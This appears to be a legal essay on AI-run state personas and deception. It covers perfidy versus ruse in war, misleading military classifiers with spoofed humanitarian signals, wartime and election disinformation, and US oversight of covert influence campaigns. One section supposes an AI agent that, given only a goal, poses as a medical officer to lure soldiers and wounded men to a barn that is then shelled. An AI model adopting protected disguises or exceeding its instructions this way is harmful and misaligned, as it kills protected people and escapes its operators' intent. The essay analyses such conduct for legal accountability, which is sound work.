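| Journalist who only publishes propaganda | No | No | Lawful |
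| Commander who issues a false order | No | Often | Ruse, though Akkuş disagrees |
| Lover who draws out a unit's position before a strike | Probably not | Yes | Probably a ruse |
| Surrender channel used to set up an attack | Yes | Yes | Prohibited |
| Medic or Red Cross worker used to set up an attack | Yes | Yes | Prohibited |

The fake deserter posts that his old brigade has run out of shells and that its officers have fled. This is ordinary wartime misinformation. It may lead to the capture of some readers who lose heart and surrender, but the lie concerned only shells and officers. Those who surrender expect the enemy to take them prisoner and treat them as the law requires, and as long as it does, nobody has betrayed that confidence.

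Journalists are civilians, so a state that invents one also feigns civilian status. The false reports may mislead readers about the war, but publishing them isn't perfidy, because they don't cause readers to hold their fire or to think themselves safe from attack. It would be perfidy if the fake journalist asked a colonel for an interview and soldiers posing as the camera crew killed the colonel, who had let them come close because he took them for civilians.

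Impersonating an enemy commander is more contentious because people may die. In *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), written for the Lieber Institute, Eric Jensen and Summer Crockett regard a faked message from a commander that moves the enemy's troops or supplies as a mere ruse. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* reaches the same conclusion about a video in which a commander appears to order his forces to retreat from important cities. It relies on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which lists bogus enemy orders as an example of a permissible ruse.

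Akkuş disagrees, and thinks a fake order could meet the criteria for perfidy if it moves troops into a compromised position where the enemy captures or kills them. But Akkuş's treatment of another example supports the majority view. In that example, a state falsely broadcasts that a village has few men left. The enemy sends 500 soldiers to capture it, and hidden troops in camouflage kill them. Akkuş first finds perfidy on a literal reading, but then concludes that the state could probably defend the broadcasts as a ruse, because the soldiers were hardly relying on their legal protections when they marched in. Soldiers who obey a false order aren't relying on those protections either, since they follow the order out of military discipline.

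The false lover is the hardest of the six. After several weeks of talking to an invented woman, a soldier sends her a photo from the school where his unit is sleeping. An analyst identifies the building, and a missile kills him. She feigned civilian status, he trusted her, and he died as a result. Arguably, her civilian status was essential to the trick, because he would never have sent the photo to an enemy officer.

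That argument probably fails, because he trusted in her affection and her discretion. The law of war does not promise a soldier that civilians will keep quiet about where he sleeps, and CCDCOE's first condition excludes confidence that rests on anything other than a protection in IHL. The operation looks more like espionage, which the law of war handles by a different route. Under Article 46 of the Protocol, a member of the armed forces whom the enemy catches spying out of uniform in its territory loses the right to be a prisoner of war. That is a real deterrent to a spy behind enemy lines, but it means nothing to an operator in an office at home, let alone to a language model. If the lover instead invites the soldier to a flat, and soldiers in civilian clothes kill him at the door, the case moves much closer to perfidy. (A strike on a school raises separate questions about the safety of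 civilians.)

In Jensen and Crockett's main scenario, a commander under heavy attack receives a fake video in which his own chief of defence staff announces that the enemy has agreed to surrender and that his forces must stand down. Enemy troops then walk into the city and open fire. The commander's soldiers had lowered their weapons because the law obliges them to accept a surrender. A fake order to retreat would also impersonate one of the victims' own officers, but it would not rely on that obligation. Whether a fake is perfidious depends on what it leads its targets to believe about legal protection, and hardly at all on whose identity the operator has faked.

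A ministry could also run a surrender channel in which an AI persona, posing as an officer, answers messages from enemy soldiers. If the ministry uses the chats to bring them out along an agreed route and then shells the route, it breaks the ban, because it kills people who thought the law entitled them to protection. It would also break the ban if the persona claimed to speak for an army unit that wanted to surrender, and the ministry used this to lure out and kill the troops sent to receive it. Perfidy doesn't require a white flag. A commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network includes clearly asking the enemy for a ceasefire while intending to betray him, and adds that misusing signals the two sides have agreed on might also count. An agreed chat address could presumably be such a signal.

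A false medic can do the same damage. The persona might ask the enemy not to fire on an ambulance route, and the ministry then sends armed vehicles down it. Or it might tell a unit to bring its wounded to a crossroads, which the artillery then hits. Völkerrechtsblog describes a variant in which a deepfaked ICRC representative invites both sides to peace talks so that one can attack the other's delegates on the way. All of these are prohibited. A medic who only asks a soldier where his unit is, as the lover did, is a harder case. I would treat it as more serious than the romance if the soldier answers to get the wounded evacuated, because he is then relying on the special protection the law gives medical care.

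A fake persona also breaks Article 37 only if the deception works. If a persona sends ten thousand soldiers a false offer of safe surrender and none of them comes out, nobody has broken the article, but the soldiers have learned to distrust such offers, including genuine ones. Killam (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, argues for punishing the attempt. AI strengthens that argument, because an operator can write to a whole army for almost no money and keep trying after many failures.

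### Emblems, flags and uniforms

Article 38 prohibits some conduct that Article 37 does not. It bans improper use of the red cross, red crescent and other emblems that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for. It also bans deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce, and use of the UN emblem without the UN's permission. These bans apply even if no one is killed, injured or captured.

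Suppose the false medic never sets up an attack. He only posts inflated casualty figures, with a red cross on his profile picture to make them believable. Article 37 permits the lie about the casualties, but the red cross very likely breaches Article 38. If he removes the emblem and writes that he works for the Red Cross, a breach is less certain, because Article 38 covers emblems, signs and signals but does not mention claims to belong to an organisation. That leaves a gap for personas that rely mostly on text. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* similarly argues that the law in general fails in its purpose of preventing bad-faith appeals to legal protection from eroding that protection.

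Under Article 39, a party may not use a neutral state's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms in an armed conflict at all. A literal reading might cover a small Swiss flag beside an invented volunteer's name, although the drafters were probably thinking of flags on vehicles and buildings.

The rule on the enemy's own symbols is looser. A party may not use them while engaging in attacks, or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". According to the Case Matrix Network, the ICRC's commentary extends the ban on using them during an attack to the preparations for it. A false commander's order is a ruse if sent as text, but a video of an AI-made general giving the same order in the enemy's uniform and insignia may break Article 39 if its purpose is to help an advance. Völkerrechtsblog calls its retreat video permissible only if it violates no other rule of IHL, and Article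 39 could plausibly be such a rule.

People have long disagreed about how far the ban extends. After the Second World War, a court tried the German officer Otto Skorzeny and others for entering combat in American uniforms and treacherously killing American soldiers. It acquitted them all and gave no legal reasoning. The case does not help answer the newer question of whether an image of a uniform on a screen counts as "use" of the uniform.

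Unlike the Protocol, the Rome Statute covers the misuse of flags, uniforms and emblems only when it results in death or serious personal injury. If the medic with the red cross on his profile causes no such harm, his state has still breached the Protocol, but the International Criminal Court cannot prosecute anyone for it.

### Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

Armies increasingly use software to classify objects as military or protected, and White, Kwik and Velenczei ask how the ban applies when a deception targets that software rather than a person. In their example, an AI surveillance system detects a convoy at dusk. The vehicles emit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a protected registry, so the system labels them medical and a second system withholds fire. The vehicles are in fact uncrewed carriers, and minutes later they release armed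 drones that kill and wound the defenders.

White, Kwik and Velenczei regard it as perfidy under existing law when one side simulates a protected signal, aims it at the opposing system, induces that system to comply with the law and exploits its compliance to harm people.

The objection comes from the wording of Article 37, which requires the deceiver to invite an adversary's confidence and lead "him" to believe something. A classifier doesn't trust or believe anything. It computes a high probability that a convoy is medical, and another program acts on that number. If perfidy consists in betraying trust, deceiving a classifier does not seem to be perfidy.

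White, Kwik and Velenczei answer that reliance should be defined by its function, so a system that holds fire because it has classified a target as protected counts as having relied on the protective signal. The ban exists to keep such signals dependable, and misusing them undermines that whether a person or a program reads them. A contrary rule would also create what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army programmed its systems to respect hospitals and ambulances, the easier it would be to attack, which would give it a reason to weaken those protections.

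The argument about incentives is strong, and it makes the functional reading attractive as an account of what states owe one another. The reading is less convincing for criminal trials, because the elements of the Rome Statute crime refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and judges are rightly reluctant to stretch a crime beyond its wording. In many cases the problem won't arise, because an officer will read the word "medical" on a display and decide not to fire, so he holds the belief himself. The problem is limited to systems that withhold fire with no person involved.

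Personas could exploit such a system too. An army might use software that scans local social media to update its list of hospitals to spare. The ministry could invent thirty residents who post over several weeks that the clinic has moved into the old school, with AI-made photos of beds in the gymnasium. Once the software had added the school to the list, a rocket launcher could fire from the playground and kill the army's soldiers a few kilometres away. On the functional reading this would be perfidy even if no soldier had read the posts, and only a lawyer who read the rule very literally would be comfortable calling it a ruse.

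It is less clear whether signals that mean nothing to people can be perfidious. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe broadcasts that sound like random noise but that the opposing system recognises as a medical convoy. They think that deliberately engineering such an input and exploiting the result would still be the wrong that Article 37 addresses, though they leave open where electronic warfare ends and perfidy begins. They may be right, but noise invites confidence only in a very extended sense, and armies have long jammed and fooled each other's sensors lawfully.

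### When an agent chooses its own disguise

Perfidy requires an intent to betray, which is easy to establish when an officer tells a model to pose as a medic. Intent is harder to establish if the officer gives an AI agent only a goal and some freedom to choose its methods, because the agent might adopt that disguise without being told to.

Suppose an officer tells an AI agent to find out where the enemy's drone crews gather, without saying what identity to use. The agent poses as a fellow soldier and learns nothing. It then tells a sergeant that it is a medical officer arranging an evacuation and needs a collection point. The sergeant brings his crew and two wounded men to a barn. The agent reports the coordinates, and artillery destroys the barn. The agent has invited the sergeant's confidence in a legal protection, and people have died as a result, but no human chose the lie.

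White, Kwik and Velenczei ask whether the people who design, deploy or direct an AI system have the purpose of exploiting legal protections, so it doesn't matter to them whether the system itself can form an intent. On that test, much depends on what the officer knew. If he read the chat before he gave the order to fire, he knew why the men were in the barn. A defence lawyer could argue that the invitation came before the intent, whereas Article 37 requires them together. This argument seems weak, because the men were still there because of the false promise when the officer decided to use it. Firing on the wounded men would raise separate problems under the rules that protect people who are out of the fight.

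If the officer saw only a set of coordinates, he did not intend to betray anyone, so on the ordinary reading he did not commit perfidy. But the people who built and approved the agent were reckless if they fielded it after tests showed that it claims to be a medic whenever other approaches fail. White, Kwik and Velenczei expressly leave open whether recklessness or foreseeability should be enough. A drawback of requiring purpose is that a ministry that never tests its agents or reads their conversations can deny intent more easily than one that does.

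Two other rules reduce the problem. Article 38 prohibits "deliberately" misusing the flag of truce and other protective signs, but its ban on improper use of the red cross omits that word. A state may therefore be in breach if its agent puts a red cross on its own profile, even if nobody intended it to. Article 36 requires parties to the Protocol to determine, when they develop or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Völkerrechtsblog and Akkuş both apply that duty to deepfakes, and it fits an agent that deceives enemy soldiers at least as well. A competent review would check which identities the agent adopts under pressure, forbid it to claim a protected one, and require somebody to look at the logs. If the agent kept posing as a medic after that and its operators kept using what it learned, their claim that they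 never intended the deception would soon become hard to believe.

Any of this would be hard to prove from outside. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect states to say that a deceptive result was an unforeseen product of the system's learning, and they think testing such a claim will probably require forensic access to the system and knowledge of its design. The enemy might recover the sergeant's phone and read everything the false medical officer wrote, but the agent's instructions would still be on a server in the other country.

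## What law protects civilians whom a state persona deceives?

Most known personas fall outside the ban on perfidy because they address civilians rather than an enemy's forces, and many operate in countries at peace with their sponsor. "Ani, 25", for example, offered her opinions to Armenian voters. International law has no general rule against lying to foreign civilians or inventing a person to do it. Civilians must therefore rely on rules that states wrote for other purposes, which are much more specific for wartime than for peacetime.

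### Wartime lies that are already unlawful

Suppose again that Marta's ministry goes to war with Tomas's country. Article 37 permits ruses and gives misinformation as an example, but this permission doesn't obviously extend to lies told to Tomas. A ruse misleads an adversary, and *Liar's war* (Katz, 2021) notes that the word "adversary" belongs to a military context. The ministry's lawyers have a simpler argument, which Wofford sets out in *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations*. Under the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 judgment, a state may do whatever international law doesn't prohibit.

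Anyone who objects to Marta therefore has to find a prohibition. In *Foghorns of war*, ICRC legal advisers Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha concede that the law of war has no provision protecting the truth or democratic processes, and that it lets a party incite civilians to oppose the other side. They then give four examples of information operations that do break the law.

The law of war prohibits threats of violence whose primary purpose is to terrorise civilians. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha argue that hackers who broadcast false air-raid alarms could violate this rule if they aim to keep the inhabitants in terror or to drive them out. Personas could have the same effect without any hacking. A ministry might use several hundred invented residents to post that a cousin in the army says the harbour district will be flattened tonight. It could argue that these posts are warnings and not threats, but that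 defence is weak when its own side has the bombers to carry out the attack.

The purpose requirement is a bigger obstacle. If the ministry wanted to fill the roads with cars and delay the army's reinforcements, it could say that terror was only a means to that end. A rumour that threatens no violence, such as a false report of an epidemic, probably falls outside the rule however frightening it is. Wofford reads the Tallinn Manual as allowing lies on Twitter that are neither an attack nor a threat of one, even when aimed at civilians.

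The ban on encouraging violations is broader. A party to a conflict must not encourage people engaged in it to break the law of war. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, when it considered a manual on psychological operations that the CIA had supplied to the contra rebels. As Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha point out, the finding concerned circumstances in which unlawful acts were likely or foreseeable. A ministry that uses invented residents to urge a militia to beat captured pilots is doing much the same as the CIA did with the manual, but in shorter messages. If the militia has already beaten prisoners, the ministry can hardly claim that more beatings were unforeseeable. It is less clear whether the Court's wording covers a call to unarmed townspeople to burn down a neighbour's shop, because they may not be "engaged in the conflict".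 Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha take the wider view that a party may not use digital platforms to encourage violence against civilians at all.

The third example involves genuine material about prisoners of war. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners from "insults and public curiosity", and publishing a prisoner's photo, private messages or recorded interrogation will often violate it. A persona that shares a video of a frightened prisoner can therefore put its sponsor in breach even if the video is genuine. An AI-made video of a prisoner who doesn't exist would be harder to fit under this rule because, unlike a fake confession by a real prisoner, it exposes no real person or family to harm.

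The last example is disinformation that obstructs humanitarian work. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect aid workers, and must allow and facilitate relief operations that they have agreed to. Suppose the ministry's personas claim that an aid agency's drivers are spying for the enemy. If the ministry can expect a mob to attack the drivers, it breaches the duty to respect them. If the agency only has to stop deliveries for a week, the ministry has still interfered with work it should have facilitated. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha call disinformation intended to interfere with such work "difficult to reconcile" with the law, which is slightly weaker than calling it unlawful. Honest criticism remains lawful, so a persona could complain about real waste at the agency.

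Medical services have similar protection. Katz cites the international lawyers Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, who equate physically disabling public health services with spreading misinformation that "fatally undermines public confidence" in them. Not every government would accept that comparison. But if it is right, a state whose personas persuade a town that its clinic is infecting patients could breach the duty to respect medical facilities, even without physically damaging the clinic.

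Few states have explained how they think these rules apply to information operations. Costa Rica has, in a national position that largely agrees with the ICRC advisers. It adds a rule from the Fourth Geneva Convention that bans propaganda aimed at getting people in occupied territory to enlist voluntarily. This is probably the most useful wartime rule for an official who wants to know in advance what is prohibited. If the ministry occupies the port and Marta tells young men there that its army pays well, the ministry breaches the rule even if that is true.

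All these rules would apply in the same way if the ministry posted under its own name. They limit what a party may say and what it may cause, and using a false identity is at most evidence of the party's intent. They therefore allow the ministry to keep posting Marta's complaints about rents and the navy throughout the war.

### False evacuation times

A lie can also lead to civilian deaths without clearly falling under any of these rules. According to Wofford, Russia has increased casualties in Ukraine by spreading disinformation about evacuation times and routes, medical resources, and aid.

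Suppose Marta posts that the last evacuation buses will leave from the school at six in the evening. In fact they leave from the harbour at noon. Forty people go to the school, miss the buses and are still in town when the shelling starts.

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and an online operation counts as an attack if its authors can reasonably expect it to cause death, injury or physical damage. If the ministry knew that its artillery would hit the school at six, it lured civilians into a bombardment, and nobody needs a special theory of disinformation to condemn that. But perhaps it only wanted to spread confusion, and the forty people died later in a strike on a nearby barracks. The link between the post and the deaths is then much weaker. (The officers who planned the strike still had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If they knew that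 Marta's post had kept forty people in town, they had to count those people.)

The duty of constant care might fill part of this gap. Article 57 of the Protocol requires a party to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, not only in attacks. But a post by an invented nurse may not be a military operation. In the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "operations" in a neighbouring article means military operations in which violence is used, and excludes ideological and political campaigns. On that reading, the duty doesn't cover Marta's complaints about rent. Her post about the buses is more likely to be covered if the army timed it to help an advance. Even then, the duty would presumably require somebody to ask who would be waiting at the school, but it doesn't specify how much risk to them would be too much.

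The ICRC's (2024) approach to harmful information focuses on the risk of harm rather than the legal category of the speech. This suits the evacuation post well, because a wrong time and place that would be harmless in peacetime can be lethal under bombardment. The approach helps a humanitarian organisation decide which posts to worry about, but officials can't use it to determine which posts are illegal.

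### Would a new rule help?

Katz describes how wartime disinformation can expose civilians to retaliatory violence, distort information they need to survive, and cause them severe mental suffering. These harms seem too grave for the law to treat disinformation as an ordinary ruse. Katz finds that humanitarian, human rights and criminal law together give civilians some protection, but with many gaps and ambiguities, and calls for the law to be clarified.

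Wofford, writing as a student editor of the Georgetown Law Technology Review, goes further and drafts a rule prohibiting information operations that are directed at civilians and threaten their survival, if the operations are "excessive in relation to the anticipated concrete benefit for the war". The rule would cover operations that don't count as attacks, including false evacuation notices. It would not cover operations that cause only inconvenience, irritation or stress, so it might leave out some of the mental suffering that concerns Katz.

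Wofford takes the word "excessive" from the principle of proportionality to keep the rule from becoming too broad. In existing law, that principle applies to harm that civilians suffer incidentally when a party attacks a military target, and it never allows a party to target the civilians themselves. Wofford's rule, however, covers operations aimed at civilians and would let a party justify them by a sufficient benefit, even a political one such as a loss of international support for the enemy. A government could thus defend a lie that endangered a town's survival by citing the votes it expected to win at the UN, which would defeat the purpose of a rule to protect civilians. Some governments would probably also argue that a new treaty banning only excessive operations had implicitly approved all the others.

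A much narrower flat ban might work better. States could agree never to knowingly give civilians false information about evacuation, shelter, medical care, food or water. Officers would know in advance what the ban forbade, and it would not cover political propaganda.

Armies would still have a serious objection to a flat ban. Suppose an attacker tells civilians to leave the eastern district so that the defenders will expect an assault there, and then attacks from the west. This is a classic ruse against the defenders, but it works only because the attacker also deceives the civilians. If the civilians spend one unnecessary night with relatives, many commanders would think a shorter battle justifies it. Wofford's balancing test could allow the feint, whereas a flat ban would not. Whether the ban is worth having depends on how often false evacuation notices kill people and how often they spare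 a town a frontal assault, and nobody seems to have good figures for either.

Governments that expect to need information operations are also unlikely to give them up in exchange for a promise they can't verify the enemy is keeping. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha acknowledge that military manuals and some experts see no problem even with disinformation meant to turn a population against its government. Wofford adds that information operations can help a weaker country resist a stronger one.

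A wider ban would be hard to enforce, but not impossible. The falsehood would be easy to prove, because anyone in town could establish afterward when the buses left. It would be much harder to prove who ran Marta and whether they knew the time was wrong. A ban on all wartime deception of civilians would be far harder to enforce, because tribunals would have to decide which side's account of the war was true.

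### Five thousand invented voters

The law of war doesn't apply if the two countries are at peace. Suppose they are, and Tomas's country is about to hold a national election. The ministry runs 5,000 AI personas who claim to live there. For six weeks they post that the parties are all the same, that voting changes nothing, and that they are staying at home this time. Two days before the election, they switch from opinions to a false claim of fact, that the vote has moved from Sunday to Tuesday because of flooding.

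The most promising rule is the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The Court called coercion the very essence of a prohibited intervention. Coercion was easy to establish in that case because the United States had armed, trained and financed rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government.

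An election plainly meets the first condition, so the argument is about coercion. The six weeks of opinions probably aren't coercive. Tomas can read a hundred posts saying that voting is pointless and still vote, so the posts put pressure on his judgement without taking the decision away from him or his country.

One can reasonably argue that the deception was coercive, because consent obtained by fraud isn't free in most areas of law, and the voters were deceived about something that mattered, whether thousands of their neighbours had given up on the election. Some scholars, including Nicholas Tsagourias, connect non-intervention to a people's right of self-determination, so the question becomes whether the foreign state has corrupted the process by which that people forms its political will. That would bring the first six weeks much closer to a violation, but the reasoning would be hard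 to limit to cases like this one. Governments have secretly supported foreign newspapers and broadcasters for generations. A rule that made all covert persuasion coercive would condemn much of their past conduct and perhaps their current conduct too, and few of them have shown any wish for one.

The false date is a much stronger case. Someone who has decided to vote and arrives on that date loses her vote without changing her mind. The state holding the election also loses some of its ability to run it. According to barnoldlaw's *Interference* (2020), the *Third Oxford Statement*, which a group of international lawyers issued before the US election that year, specifically covers operations that harm the provision of "procedural information about how to participate in an electoral process". The lawyers wanted states neither to conduct nor to assist these operations.

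Even here, the *Nicaragua* judgment doesn't settle whether an attempt to coerce is enough. If election officials correct the rumour within an hour and only a dozen people miss the vote, it is hard to say the country was coerced, though the ministry's intent was the same as if 100,000 had stayed at home.

Governments' own statements don't resolve this either. Gooden, in *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict*, counted 42 states that had published positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, only seven of which directly addressed disinformation. (Khotcholava, in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, put the number of published positions at 37 in October 2026, so the two evidently count differently.) Six of the seven states (Austria, Costa Rica, Germany, New Zealand, Poland and the United States) discuss disinformation as a possible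 intervention. Their examples include foreign election interference, disinformation that affects a state's health policies, and deliberate incitement of riots or civil strife. Whether any of these counts as intervention still depends on coercion. The 5,000 personas would probably count as election interference in ordinary speech from the first day, but these six governments wouldn't necessarily call the opinions unlawful.

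### Is sovereignty a rule of its own?

A state that can't prove coercion may argue that the personas violated its sovereignty. The United Kingdom has rejected this argument since 2018. It holds that sovereignty is a principle from which other rules follow, and that a cyber operation that breaks none of those rules is lawful. France, Germany and the Netherlands are among the states that treat sovereignty as a rule that an operation can break directly.

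The dispute matters because coercion is not part of the usual test for a breach of sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual's test instead requires certain effects on the state's territory or interference with an inherently governmental function, such as holding elections. On this view, the false polling date is fairly clearly unlawful because it disrupts the vote, even if it doesn't coerce the state. The opinions would probably remain lawful, since propaganda alone doesn't usually meet either condition. The same campaign could therefore be illegal on its last weekend under France's view of sovereignty, but arguably legal throughout under the United Kingdom's.

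States that accept that sovereignty is a rule haven't agreed on its limits. Gooden reports that Switzerland finds it particularly hard to define a violation of sovereignty in cyberspace and thinks the question isn't conclusively settled.

### Human rights across a border

Human rights law may fit the voters best, because it protects people and not just states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees the rights to vote, to hold opinions without interference, and to seek and receive information. The false date directly damages the right to vote. Costa Rica, Austria and the Netherlands have all connected disinformation to human rights in their national positions, and according to Gooden, the Dutch position also lists health and education.

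The weakness is that a state owes most of these duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which traditionally means people on its territory or under its control elsewhere, and Tomas is neither. Some scholars argue for a functional test, in which a state has duties towards people abroad when it has real power over whether they can enjoy a right. That test could cover a state whose 5,000 personas hide the date of an election, but it would be much harder to apply to a ministry that has merely argued with Tomas. Governments have also generally been reluctant to take on duties to everybody they can reach online.

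Tomas's own government has the more firmly established duties. *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, a later document from the same Oxford Process series, published in 2021, covers information operations in general. It says that states must protect people in their jurisdiction from other states' information operations, and that measures which interfere with rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The government could publicise the correct date and ask platforms to remove the false one. A law against urging people not to vote would be much harder to justify, because many real citizens hold that opinion and are entitled to express it. Costa Rica similarly warns that measures against online disinformation may limit the right to receive and impart information.

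Incitement is different because the Covenant requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Oxford Statement applies this duty to speech within a state's jurisdiction. If operators in the ministry's own country used the 5,000 personas to urge the townspeople to drive out a religious minority, the ministry couldn't easily argue that the victims lived too far away for the duty to apply.

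Human rights law is also strongest when a state deceives its own citizens, because it owes them the full set of rights. The rule of non-intervention doesn't help them, since a state can't intervene in its own internal affairs. The Iranian programmes that Anthropic exposed addressed people in Iran as well as foreigners. If the ministry used its 5,000 personas to give its own voters a false polling date, there would be no jurisdiction problem, but those voters would still need a court willing to hear their case.

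### What the lawyers and the UN have agreed

The 2021 Oxford Statement had 111 signatories, most of them academic lawyers, and it doesn't bind any state. Such statements can still have some influence. Costa Rica, for example, cites this one to support its position that parties to a conflict must not encourage violations of the law of war.

It is less helpful on what the ministry may do in peacetime. It tells states to refrain from information operations "when they would violate the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention", without specifying when they would. Its definition of an information operation covers any use of digital resources to change or reinforce an audience's attitudes, which would include an embassy's honest advertisement as well as Marta. Nothing in the text makes a false identity unlawful in itself. So many lawyers might not have agreed to a stricter text.

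Governments have agreed on less. A UN working group open to all member states discussed security in the use of information and communications technologies from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus. The report, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), notes a "worrying increase" in covert information campaigns that states use to influence the processes, systems and stability of other states. It also says that such campaigns can harm individuals and that AI models have made malicious activity, including deepfakes, easier.

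These passages are in the chapter on threats. The chapter on international law reaffirms that states must not intervene in one another's internal affairs, including by digital means, but it doesn't explain what would make an information campaign coercive. The report also states that conduct short of force may still conflict with other principles of international law, such as state sovereignty and the ban on intervention. Both sides of the sovereignty dispute could accept that sentence, because it lists sovereignty alongside a recognised rule but calls both principles.

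The report gives humanitarian law even less attention. It repeats a 2021 passage stating that this law applies only in armed conflict and that states need to study how and when its principles apply. Gooden calls the treatment of humanitarian law and human rights tokenistic and the report as a whole a neglected opportunity. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that followed the talks, the chair also removed a reference to a resolution adopted by the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent on protecting civilians from digital operations in armed conflict.

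The report also restates 11 voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, including that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. This norm would help against firms that sell personas abroad if the campaigns were clearly wrongful. But six weeks of fake opinions probably break no rule, so a government that hosts the operators can reply that there is no wrongful act to stop. The report adds that the norms are not meant to prohibit conduct that international law otherwise allows.

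The text is so thin because states disagreed about whether new law was needed. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes one group, including the EU's members, Japan and Israel, that considered existing law sufficient and wanted to work out how it applies. Another group, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, wanted new binding rules. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua were also cautious about applying humanitarian law to cyberspace. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that states even debated how far disinformation belonged in the working group's mandate. Companies have traced persona networks to Russia, China and Iran, so a government's support for a treaty is a poor guide to whether it will show restraint in the meantime.

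A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the working group. It held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists disinformation among the main threats that delegates raised. One of the body's two thematic groups covers emerging threats and critical infrastructure, and the other covers the basic capacities states need to protect that infrastructure and implement the existing framework. The 5,000 personas wouldn't fit easily into either group, because they can send voters to the polls on the wrong day without interfering with voting machines.

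## Who approves and oversees a government's own covert personas?

International law doesn't restrict most peacetime persuasion, so the limits on a persona network often come from the government that runs it. The United States is the easiest country to study because its main statutes are public. Under them, the president normally has to approve a CIA network and tell Congress's intelligence committees about it before it starts. The military reports its networks to different committees, usually afterwards.

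### The covert-action route

US law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. Personas that pose as foreigners and argue about politics easily fit that definition, unless an exception applies.

Until 1974, no statute required the president to tell Congress about covert action. President Eisenhower had no such statutory duty when he authorised the CIA to orchestrate the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, as DeVine (2022) recounts in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. Congress imposed the requirement after press reports about CIA programmes in Southeast Asia and the agency's surveillance of antiwar activists at home. It tightened the rules in 1991, after the Reagan administration had secretly sent the proceeds of Iranian arms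 sales to the contras.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* now sets out the following procedure:

1. The president signs a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding lists each agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, and specifies whether any outside party will do so. No agency may spend money on the action without one.
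2. The president reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, before the action begins.
3. The agencies keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures.
4. The president notifies the committees in writing of any significant change to the action.

In an emergency, the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding can't approve anything that has already happened. It also can't authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a US statute, but the provision doesn't mention international law.

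The president can also restrict who hears about an action. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", notice may go only to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. Other committee members learn that a finding exists and get a general description. After 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or explain to the eight in writing why it must stay restricted. The statute allows the president to give no advance notice in some cases, as long as the president informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and gives reasons.

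The statute requires the president to inform the committees but not to obtain their consent. They can object in private, and Congress can refuse to fund an activity.

The statute's only rule about audiences protects Americans by banning covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media".

### The CIA on Chinese social media

Reuters reported in March 2024, citing former US officials, that Donald Trump had authorised a campaign of this kind in 2019. A small CIA team used false online identities to spread criticism of Xi Jinping's government on Chinese social media, and leaked damaging material to news outlets abroad. The operatives alleged that Communist Party members were hiding illicit money overseas and that the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme, was corrupt and wasteful. The officials said these stories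 were based in fact. One aim was to make China's leaders waste resources hunting for intruders on their own tightly controlled internet.

Reuters reported no use of AI, and no language model in 2019 could have sustained such personas. But the legal requirements would have been the same with AI: the campaign needed a finding, and the intelligence committees should have received notice of it. Neither document is public. The CIA declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the campaign had any effect or continued under Joe Biden. The public learned about the campaign roughly five years later, from former officials, and still can't tell whether the committees seriously questioned it.

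### The military route

The definition of covert action exempts "traditional" military activities, a term that no statute defines. A 1991 congressional report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), describes them as activities that a US commander directs, that relate to hostilities under way or anticipated, and in which the American role in the overall operation is apparent or will be acknowledged. Personas posing as residents of a country at peace would be very unlikely to qualify.

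Section 1631 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code section *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, affirms that the military may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment", including for influence, short of hostilities and away from any fighting. It classifies such operations as traditional military activities. The president or the Secretary of Defense must authorise them, but the president does not have to sign a finding.

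Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, describes these operations as military covert action in all but name, and objects to the label "clandestine". That word used to mean that nobody should notice the operation, while "covert" meant that nobody should learn who was behind it. A persona works only if people notice its posts, so by the older usage it is covert.

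The exemption removed the requirement to notify the intelligence committees, but section 1631 requires the Secretary to brief the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers at least once a quarter. The briefings must cover the previous quarter's significant operations, including every clandestine one. Chesney thought Congress had probably made a mistake by not also setting a 48-hour reporting deadline, as it had for sensitive military cyber operations.

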